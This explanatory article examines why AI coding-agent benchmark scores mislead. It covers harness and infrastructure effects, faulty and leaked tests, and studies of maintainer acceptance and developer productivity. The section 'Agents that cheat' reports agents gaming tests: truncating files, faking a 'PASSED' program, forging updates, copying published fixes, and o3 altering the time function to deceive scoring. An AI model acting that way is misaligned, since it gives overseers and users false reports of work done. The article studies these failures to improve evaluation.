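Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues studied such effects on a larger scale in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). They ran nine models on nine benchmarks for coding, science, web browsing and customer service, in 21,730 attempts that cost about $40,000. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a harness designed for repairing software beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI models in another. One pairing of model and harness on that benchmark cost $171 and another cost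 $1,577, though their scores differed by only 2 points.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a later and larger version of this leaderboard to ask whether more tasks would solve the problem. They split the variation in scores into parts and defined the reliability of a model ranking as

*V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model, task)/*t* + *V*(model, harness)/*h* + *V*(rest)/(*t* × *h*)]

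*V*(model) is how much the models differ on average across tasks and harnesses. *V*(model, task) is how much those differences change from task to task, and *V*(model, harness) is how much they change from harness to harness. *V*(rest) is the remaining variation, *t* is the number of tasks, and *h* is the number of harnesses. A reliability of 1 means new tasks and harnesses would give the same ranking.

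Adding tasks shrinks every term in the denominator that contains *t*, but not the harness term. If models varied as much in how well they suited a harness as in general strength, a benchmark with one harness could not exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it had. With three harnesses, the limit would be 0.75.

In the real data, rankings of model-harness pairs had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of models alone had reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark, and even an unlimited number of tasks would have raised these by no more than about 0.10. The estimates for models alone are rough because even the larger version of the leaderboard had only two or three harnesses per benchmark. Still, these results give buyers good reason to look for scores for the exact model and harness they plan to use. A claim that one model is better than another regardless of harness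 should be based on results from several harnesses.

### One model, one day, 62.7% and 99.9%

The most extreme example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. An agent must work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on the same set of games in its Provider Adapter harness.

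The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ mostly in memory. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, so any reasoning not in those notes is lost after each move. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes the history when it grows too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
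| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning made much more difference when the model did not retain its earlier reasoning than when it could build on earlier work, where the effect was small. This may help explain why studies disagree about the value of reasoning effort. Kapoor and colleagues found no improvement from higher effort in 21 of 36 comparisons. Their summary describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy" in most runs, but the 21 include ties, and some benchmarks had so few tasks that chance could hide a real gain.

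OpenAI had argued for the change in memory before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise its history. OpenAI argues that these settings match how people use its models in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test without them understates what customers get. ARC Prize replies that one plain interface lets it compare all companies' models on equal terms, and that a truly general AI should manage with it. Astra's higher score is more relevant to someone who will use it with OpenAI's settings, while the Standard score is a better starting point for comparing it with another company's model.

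Comparing scores from different harnesses is badly misleading. After the launch, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only the second score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement on 7.8%.

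### Time limits and computer memory

Even with the same model and harness, a more powerful computer can raise the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a Terminal-Bench 2.0 experiment that varied only the limits on memory and processing power. With the strictest limits, 5.8% of attempts failed because of the infrastructure, for example when the system stopped a program that briefly used too much memory. With three times the recommended resources, such failures fell to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway.

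Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6. The agents had begun to succeed with methods that needed a bigger machine. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard tools. Under tight limits, this uses up the memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. Tight limits favour the second approach, so a change of machine can favour one model over another. In total, removing the limits added 6 points. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the usual memory added 1.54 points.

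Anthropic advises readers to doubt score gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. Anthropic sells some of the ranked models and tested mainly its own, but the advice does not obviously favour them, and the mechanism should apply to any agent that runs programs.

Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely reach, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. Sonnet used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. A shorter limit would have lowered Sonnet's score more than Opus's, so the time limit partly determines how much a benchmark rewards slow, persistent work.

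Terminal-Bench has also adopted version numbers that show when old scores stop being comparable. If the first number changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, evaluators must run the agents again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved work, and if the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

### When developers run the test themselves

A company that reports its own score can choose the harness, the reasoning effort and the machine. Even without cheating, these choices make the score hard to compare with a rival's. OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compares this with two results from the mini-SWE-agent harness: about 81% in a reproduction for the leaderboard and 83% in a run by Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

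Those 5 to 7 points were enough to change the ranking. Anthropic reported 84.3% for Claude Fable 5 in mini-SWE-agent. That is almost 4 points below OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.5, but 1 to 3 points above GPT-5.5's score in the same harness, a lead too small to settle which model is better. Claude Fable 5's score also includes work by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which took over the 20.9% of attempts that safety filters blocked.

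Public tables can also add bias. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Epoch AI lists only the best-scoring harness for each model, so a model tested in many harnesses has more chances of a lucky high score. A company gets a similar advantage on Arena when it tests many private versions.

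## Faulty tests, leaked answers and agents that cheat

Comparisons between scores can mislead because a task's tests don't always show whether an agent repaired the bug. Tests may reject a correct repair because it differs from the one the original developers wrote, which makes a model look weaker than it is. A model may also look stronger than it is because the tests accept a wrong repair, or because the agent remembers the published answer, looks it up or tampers with the grading.

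Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose an agent really repairs a share *p* of the bugs, the tests reject a share *a* of its correct repairs, and it gets credit for a share *b* of the tasks it did not solve. Its score is then

*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

With *p* = 60%, *a* = 10% and *b* = 15%, the score is 54% + 6% = 60%, which equals *p* only because the two errors cancel out. A stronger agent with *p* = 70% would score 67.5%, so its lead would shrink from 10 points to 7.5. The ranking can change if *b* differs between agents. If the weaker agent looks up answers and gets credit for 40% of the tasks it can't solve, it scores 70% and takes the lead.

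### Tests that reject correct repairs

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were causing the slowdown. The audit covered the 138 of the 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

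In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. For example, the developers of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, put part of one repair in a new function called get_annotation. The bug report never mentions that name, but the tests import it, so a repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the description asked for. One SymPy task describes a single bug in a function, but the developers fixed three bugs together and the tests check all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

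The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks that o3, a strong model, failed to solve consistently, and OpenAI audited those because unfair tests are most likely to be among them. The faulty tasks number 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Some of the other 362 may be faulty too, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests can't be impossible to pass. An agent that solved every task except the 82 would score 83.6%. The best models were already within 3 points of that, which left the benchmark little room to show further progress.

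Epoch AI had arrived at a lower figure eight months earlier. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best agents on the leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 invalid. They applied that rate to other tasks that most of the agents had failed, and estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark was faulty. OpenAI may have found more faults because it had more people check each task. Brand and Denain say they judged strictly, so leniency doesn't explain the difference. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though the same page still gives the 5–10% estimate.

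### The replacement was faulty too

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, made by Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. In July it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and that two separate reviews then examined them. In the first, AI agents reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 judged broken (27.4% of the public set). In the second, five human engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI's headline figure of about 30% lies between the two. Unlike the 59.4%, it is a share of the whole public set, but it could be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged.

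Most of these faults lower scores. Some tests were too strict, some task descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced, and other descriptions pointed to the wrong behaviour. In one task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specified one space but the hidden test required two. Weak tests raise scores. The engineers identified them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%.

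Excluding the tasks with weak tests, roughly a quarter of the benchmark had faults that should make correct work fail. An agent that solved everything else would score about 75–77%, yet the best reported score was 80.3%. Agents may be able to pass some of the broken tasks by following a project's conventions closely or guessing well, or some passes may not have come from solving the task.

OpenAI also notes that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise came from changes in how the models were tested. GPT-5 scored the original 23.3%, but Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists it at 41.8% in a later table. For that table, Scale allowed most models 250 turns instead of 50 and removed the cost limit. Looser limits may account for about a third of the 57-point rise. The 80.3% was Claude Fable 5's score in Anthropic's own harness, according to the score-tracking site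 Wombatech.

On its page for the benchmark, Scale Labs describes an attempt to prevent unfair tests. People added a list of requirements to each task, sometimes including the names the tests rely on, and checked that the tests were relevant and gave stable results. The page doesn't discuss OpenAI's audit.

A critic had warned about the benchmark months before OpenAI changed its mind. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reports a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks. In one task, the original programmers had mistakenly made an "is not one of" check behave like "is one of". They later fixed it, but the benchmark uses tests from before the fix, so correct code fails. A commenter who audited the full set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Both audits were informal, but they agree fairly well with OpenAI's.

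OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want the benchmark gone. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that the withdrawal accompanied the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder pointed out that the previous model, GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 in Codex on Artificial Analysis's version of SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. OpenAI's findings are probably sound even so. The LessWrong critic, who had no such product to sell, found the same kinds of fault, and Artificial Analysis had also dropped the benchmark in June after finding that some models copied answers.

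### Answers the model has already seen

OpenAI first suspected contamination in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests reject any fix that lacks an option called edit_only, which the bug report doesn't require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such an option around version 4.1. A test like this unfairly lowers the score of a model that works only from the bug report and favors one that learned Django's release notes in training.

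To find out how common this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the tests and the developers' fix. It then had 15 turns to draw out what the model had memorized, and could change tactics after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not given away the answer.

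All three models reproduced the original repair or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the source code of Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. Gemini gave the repaired line of code and its place in the file when shown only a task's identification number.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. It is weaker evidence of how much their scores rose as a result, because OpenAI published a few examples rather than a count for each model. A model may recite a repair under persistent questioning but not recall it while working on the bug, or it may reveal nothing in 15 turns and still have memorized something useful. When OpenAI ran the same kind of probe on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a whole repair exactly.

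A model may know these projects unusually well even if it hasn't memorised any of the fixes. Nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, as Brand and Denain note, and half of the bug reports date from 2020 or earlier. A model wouldn't know a company's private code this well, so a score on Django bugs may overstate how well an agent would do there.

### Tests that accept wrong repairs

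A repair can pass every test and still be wrong if the tests check too little. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their repair, so an agent may break another part of the project and still get credit. The LessWrong audit found a plainer example in SWE-bench Pro. The task was to let people register on a web forum with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address.

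Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, tried to count such false passes on five benchmarks. Their system, TestJack, gives an AI agent a submission that has already passed. The agent splits the task description into separate requirements, looks for any that the code might violate, and writes a new test for each suspicion. A test counts against the submission only if it meets three conditions:

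- It checks something that the description requires.
- The benchmark's reference solution passes it.
- The submitted code fails it.

A test written from the description alone could contain a misunderstanding, which becomes clear when the reference solution fails the test. But if tests were based only on the reference solution, they would reject solutions with harmless differences, such as a differently worded error message. A second AI agent therefore rereads the description, without relying on the reference solution, and discards tests that require more than the description does.

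| Benchmark | Runs that passed | Share TestJack rejected | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

DeepSWE supplied 80% of the rejected runs, so the overall figure of one false pass in three mostly reflects that benchmark. Its high rate is disappointing because its makers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch to avoid the weak tests that come with open-source code. But DeepSWE's tasks are long, and a long task has more requirements to miss, so the high rate doesn't necessarily mean the tests were written carelessly.

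The number of false passes depends on how much an agent should infer from a vague task description. Yao and colleagues also tried a smaller audit, which checks up to three runs per task and replays the resulting tests on all the others. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, it rejected 64% of passing runs. The full audit rejected 43%, and confirmed only about half of the smaller audit's rejections. They attribute most of the disagreement to underspecified descriptions. Running a test shows whether the code fails it, but an AI model (GPT-5.5 in the audit) still has to judge whether the description asked for the behaviour being tested.

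TestJack also examines only runs that passed, so its corrections can only lower a score. It doesn't add points for correct repairs that the original tests rejected. Perhaps a quarter of SWE-bench Pro tasks have tests that reject correct repairs, so the corrected 36.4% probably underestimates what the model can do.

SWE-Bench+, an earlier study from 2024, looked for false passes by having people read the repairs. Removing the suspect passes lowered one agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. Some of those passes were suspect only because the bug report contained the solution. Brand and Denain object that real bug reports often suggest a fix, so an agent that uses the suggestion isn't doing anything unusual. By their reasoning, the true score was between the two figures.

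UTBoost and SWE-ABS automate the work by adding tests to each task before any agent attempts it. When Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on the same three benchmarks, it caught only about a tenth of the runs that their full audit rejected. They were comparing a rival's method with their own, but a low catch rate is believable, since a test writer can't foresee every strange thing an agent will do. PatchDiff instead compares the behaviour of an agent's submitted repair with that of the developers' repair. Reviewers could confirm an error in only 28.6% of the differing repairs they examined, and they could not judge most of the rest.

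### Agents that cheat

Some of the runs that TestJack rejected involved reward hacking rather than oversights, meaning that the agent got the point by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. In one DeepSWE task, the tests checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. An agent's code cut the end off the file until it was small enough, leaving data that no program could decompress.

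An agent can also attack the grading directly. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version of the benchmark, describes a script that repairs nothing but gets full marks by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED". It also reports that some agents forged a needed update when they could not download it. Neither trick appears in the list of changes to the project's source code, which is what a reviewer would normally read.

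More often, the agent finds the published fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Cursor had an AI auditor read the full record of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 (Max). In 57% of them, the agent found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's stored history for the later change that fixed the bug. Cursor's test files still contained that history because Cursor had downloaded them before the makers of SWE-bench removed it.

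In 63% of the passing attempts, the agent had retrieved the answer. But when Cursor blocked access to the web and the project's history, Opus's score fell by only 14 points. Copied passes made up about 55% of all tasks, so the agent could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of the tasks where it copied by itself. Copying takes only a few commands and uses far fewer tokens than a real investigation, so an agent that copies will look more efficient than it would be on a new bug.

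Other models gained more from leaked answers. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0% under the same restrictions. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports a 21.5-point drop for GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. Jain also reports that the agent tried to cheat more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

Agents can pick up this behaviour from training on tasks with the same weaknesses. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Poolside, which builds coding models, found that one model's score on SWE-bench Pro had risen by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put the model first on the leaderboard. According to Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, staff became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the same rise. The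 model had learned to find the fix in the project's history.

Cheating can make a measurement almost meaningless. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR had already caught models such as o3 altering the function that tells a program the time to deceive the scoring software. In June 2026 it gave three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. The horizon gets longer as the evaluator accepts more cheating as success, so a reader who sees only one of these figures needs to know how METR treated the cheating.

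### Whether the rankings survive

A buyer could still trust the order of inflated scores if leaks and loopholes helped every model equally. Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses several programming languages, allow a partial check of this. Cursor ran 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort with and without access to leaked answers. The table shows five of these combinations.

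| Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Max) | 1st, 91.2% | 1st, 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Max) | 3rd, 84.8% | 3rd, 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 9th, 79.2% | 18th, 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | 10th, 79.0% | 11th, 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Max) | 15th, 76.3% | 8th, 76.1% |

The top three kept their places. Composer fell from the middle to last, while Opus 4.6 climbed seven places even though its score hardly changed. Much of the movement in the middle means little, because places 8 to 15 in the restricted run are less than 2 points apart. Composer's fall is harder to dismiss, and Cursor had no reason to invent a result that makes its own product look bad.

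Restricting access changed the measured progress between models more than it changed the order at the top. In their Max settings, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points with open access, but by only 6 with restricted access. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore came from finding answers. Newer Claude models gained more from open access than older ones. OpenAI's models gained less, and the gain did not increase in newer models.

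Scale also tests models on private tasks, which come from start-ups' own code and have no published fixes. GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. With only 276 private tasks, each private score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the change in ranking could easily be chance. Both models scored lower on the private tasks, but those tasks may just be harder, so the drop is not a reliable measure of contamination.

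Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in June, and the ranking changed. GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points, passing Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code came first with 77. GPT-5.5 may have risen partly because OpenAI's models had benefited less from copied answers. But the new benchmark also has different tasks, and a model could simply be better at those. The cleanest check would be to rank models again on only the sound tasks of SWE-bench Verified and Pro, but OpenAI published no such ranking with either audit.

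A lead of 10 points or more between models that behave similarly will probably remain after the benchmark is fixed. A smaller lead may disappear, particularly if only one of the models searches for answers.

### How far the remedies go

Scale tried to keep SWE-bench Pro's public tasks out of training data by choosing projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. It hoped that companies would avoid such code for legal reasons. This may have worked to some extent, since OpenAI found less memorisation in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. But a licence doesn't stop an agent from opening a web page during the test, which is how most of the cheating happened.

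Keeping tasks secret helps more, provided that the answers are secret too. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes FrontierCode-AA 2.0, a benchmark of 132 unreleased tasks that the company has used since November. The tasks come from real open-source projects and agents have internet access, so an agent that identifies the project may still find the original fix. Tasks from private companies' code, like Scale's, avoid this problem. But outsiders can't inspect secret tasks, so faults in them may go unnoticed. Outsiders and competitors found many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro.

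Benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench and SWE-rebench use dated tasks to guard against memorised answers, but they constantly need new tasks, and each new batch may differ in difficulty. Brand and Denain mention that on an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal, a model did better on bugs reported after its training data ended, perhaps because those bugs were easier. New tasks can also have weak tests, and an agent that can search the web may find a fix published last week.

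Restricting what the agent can reach is the most direct way to stop copying. Cursor removes the project's history before the agent starts and restores it only for grading. It also blocks the network except for sites that supply standard software packages. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* goes further by applying the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project and running the tests there, so a fake Python program left in the original copy can't affect the results. Forgeries inside the changes themselves would still carry over, so it checks for those separately. Real developers do search the web, so a restricted test measures a slightly different job, but that drawback seems acceptable for a benchmark built from old public bugs.

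Reading transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, catches cheating that restrictions miss. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, Artificial Analysis has an AI judge read every attempt that passed, and gives zero to any agent that edited the tests, copied the reference solution or downloaded the expected output. Agents may read a library's documentation, and an agent that searches for the answer without finding it still passes if it then works it out. These distinctions are sensible, but there are too many for a simple filter to apply. The company also reports how often it withdraws a pass, which buyers couldn't learn from the score alone. The judge is Claude Sonnet 5, from a company whose models are on the leaderboard, and the methodology doesn't give the judge's error rate. The results would be more convincing if people checked a sample of its decisions.

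Transcripts and restrictions don't help when the test itself is wrong. DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch, so agents had no original repairs to copy, but TestJack rejected a larger share of its passes than of SWE-bench Pro's. Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE in October, so its index has had three different sources of software-repair tasks since May. People need to check both the correct work that a benchmark fails and the wrong work that it passes, and to repeat those checks as agents find new ways to pass.

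An agent may also notice that it is taking a test. One of Cursor's tasks used a bug reported in 2019 in jq, a program for handling data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug but couldn't, because the copy of jq installed on the machine was newer than the fix. It concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix. Blocking the web would have stopped that search, but the agent would still have known that the task was old.

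## From passing tests to useful software

Even a fair test covers only part of a software job. Suppose the salon owner asks a developer to stop customers from booking the same slot twice. The developer first has to find out what she means, because a mother might book two chairs at once for herself and her daughter. A colleague then reviews the change and may send it back because it duplicates existing code. Whoever adds online payments next year has to understand the change, and if it fails on a Saturday morning, the salon loses a day's bookings.

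A SWE-bench task leaves out nearly all of this. The agent can't ask anyone what a bug report means. OpenAI points out that such reports often came out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, the people who look after a project and decide which changes to accept. The tasks also come from public projects, whereas a company's own code can run to millions of lines. Nobody has to use or maintain the agent's code after the tests have run.

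A benchmark score that overstates real-world success could still help a buyer choose a model. If every model's success rate on real jobs were 40% of its score, models scoring 80% and 60% would succeed on 32% and 24% of jobs. Both scores would be far too high, but the ranking would be right, which is mainly what a buyer needs. A manager deciding how much checking to pay for, however, needs the real success rate.

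### What maintainers would accept

To measure how far SWE-bench scores overstate success, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who had written each one. They could accept a change or ask for more work. They had no access to the projects' usual automatic checks, but METR told them the changes had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

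Reviewers can disagree even about good code, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After adjusting for inconsistent reviewers, the maintainers' score was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test score. METR's counts imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks, and that the maintainers would have accepted the changes on about 21%, or 31% after the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would therefore have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed.

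The adjustment is the least certain part of this result. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human-written changes, so its margin of error is about 13 points, which METR did not include in its margins. A baseline of 55% would reduce the gap to about 18 points, and a baseline of 81% would increase it to about 30. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. In a check of 31 failed changes, it found a valid repair on only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI's audit found many more unfair tests, though it looked at the tasks most likely to have them. If METR's small check missed some valid repairs, the true acceptance rate is somewhat higher than METR's estimate.

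The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the bug, some because they broke other code, and some that worked because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't fix the bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

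Human contributors usually get comments and try again, but the agents had only one attempt. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot meet maintainers' standards, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. Its result applies to an agent that works alone and submits its first version, as agents do on SWE-bench.

### Do developers finish sooner?

An agent's change can save time even if a developer has to correct it. METR tested whether AI saved developers time in early 2025, when the best models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

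The developers had expected AI to speed them up, as Fortune reported, and they overestimated its benefit by an average of 40 percentage points. The models in that trial are now far out of date, but it is still a good reason to be cautious about developers' own estimates of the time AI saves them.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones finished 4% faster. Both confidence intervals range from a clear speedup to a 9% slowdown.

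These figures probably understate the benefit, because the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most were often missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves half an hour on eight of them and 8 hours on each of the other two, for a total saving of 20%. If she keeps those two out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of only 5%.

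METR also had trouble measuring time, because some developers worked on other things while their agents ran. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a 2026 reanalysis, estimates an overall speedup of 6%, or about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour AI. Selection may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

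Both trials compared work with AI to work without it, so they can't show whether a higher-ranked model would have helped more than a lower-ranked one.

### More code than people can review

If AI speeds up only the writing of code, a team may soon have more code than it can check. Suppose a new feature takes 40 hours: 10 to write the code and 30 to settle the requirements, review, test and release it. An agent that writes code five times as fast saves 8 hours, so the team can finish 25% more features in the same time. If the developers instead spend as many hours on coding as before, they will produce five times as much code for the same reviewers to check.

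*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a change that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the change to the project.

In the records He and colleagues had for 802 developers, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month by April 2026, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how it changed among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at April's level of use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers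 chose when to start using AI and some other methods gave much smaller estimates.

The company had made the number of pull requests a target, so developers had a reason to inflate it. He and colleagues found little sign that they did. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have made it shrink. Bug fixes and new features also increased faster than pull requests as a whole.

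The company's basic quality measures stayed fairly steady. The share of pull requests that developers merged slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes did not rise. But developers undo a change only if somebody notices a problem, and people were checking less of the code. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests by the end. The steady figures make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they might not reflect problems in code that works now and will be hard to change in two years.

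Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be falling behind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the public code of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 46% as many on other changes, as they had left on changes in early 2024. Some of the other changes may also have involved AI that left no trace.

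The company's older code also benefited less. Adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a company with mostly old code would probably gain less than average.

### From lines of code to releases

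A merged pull request is not yet a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through the later stages of production. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, while interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer.

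| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Agents that work without supervision bring the total rise in commits to about 180%. Demirer and colleagues contrast this with a 30% rise in releases, as does Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, but the two figures cover different sets of tools. The 30% includes only autocomplete and interactive agents, because unsupervised agents can't publish a release themselves. Those two kinds of tool raised commits by about 145%, still almost five times the rise in releases.

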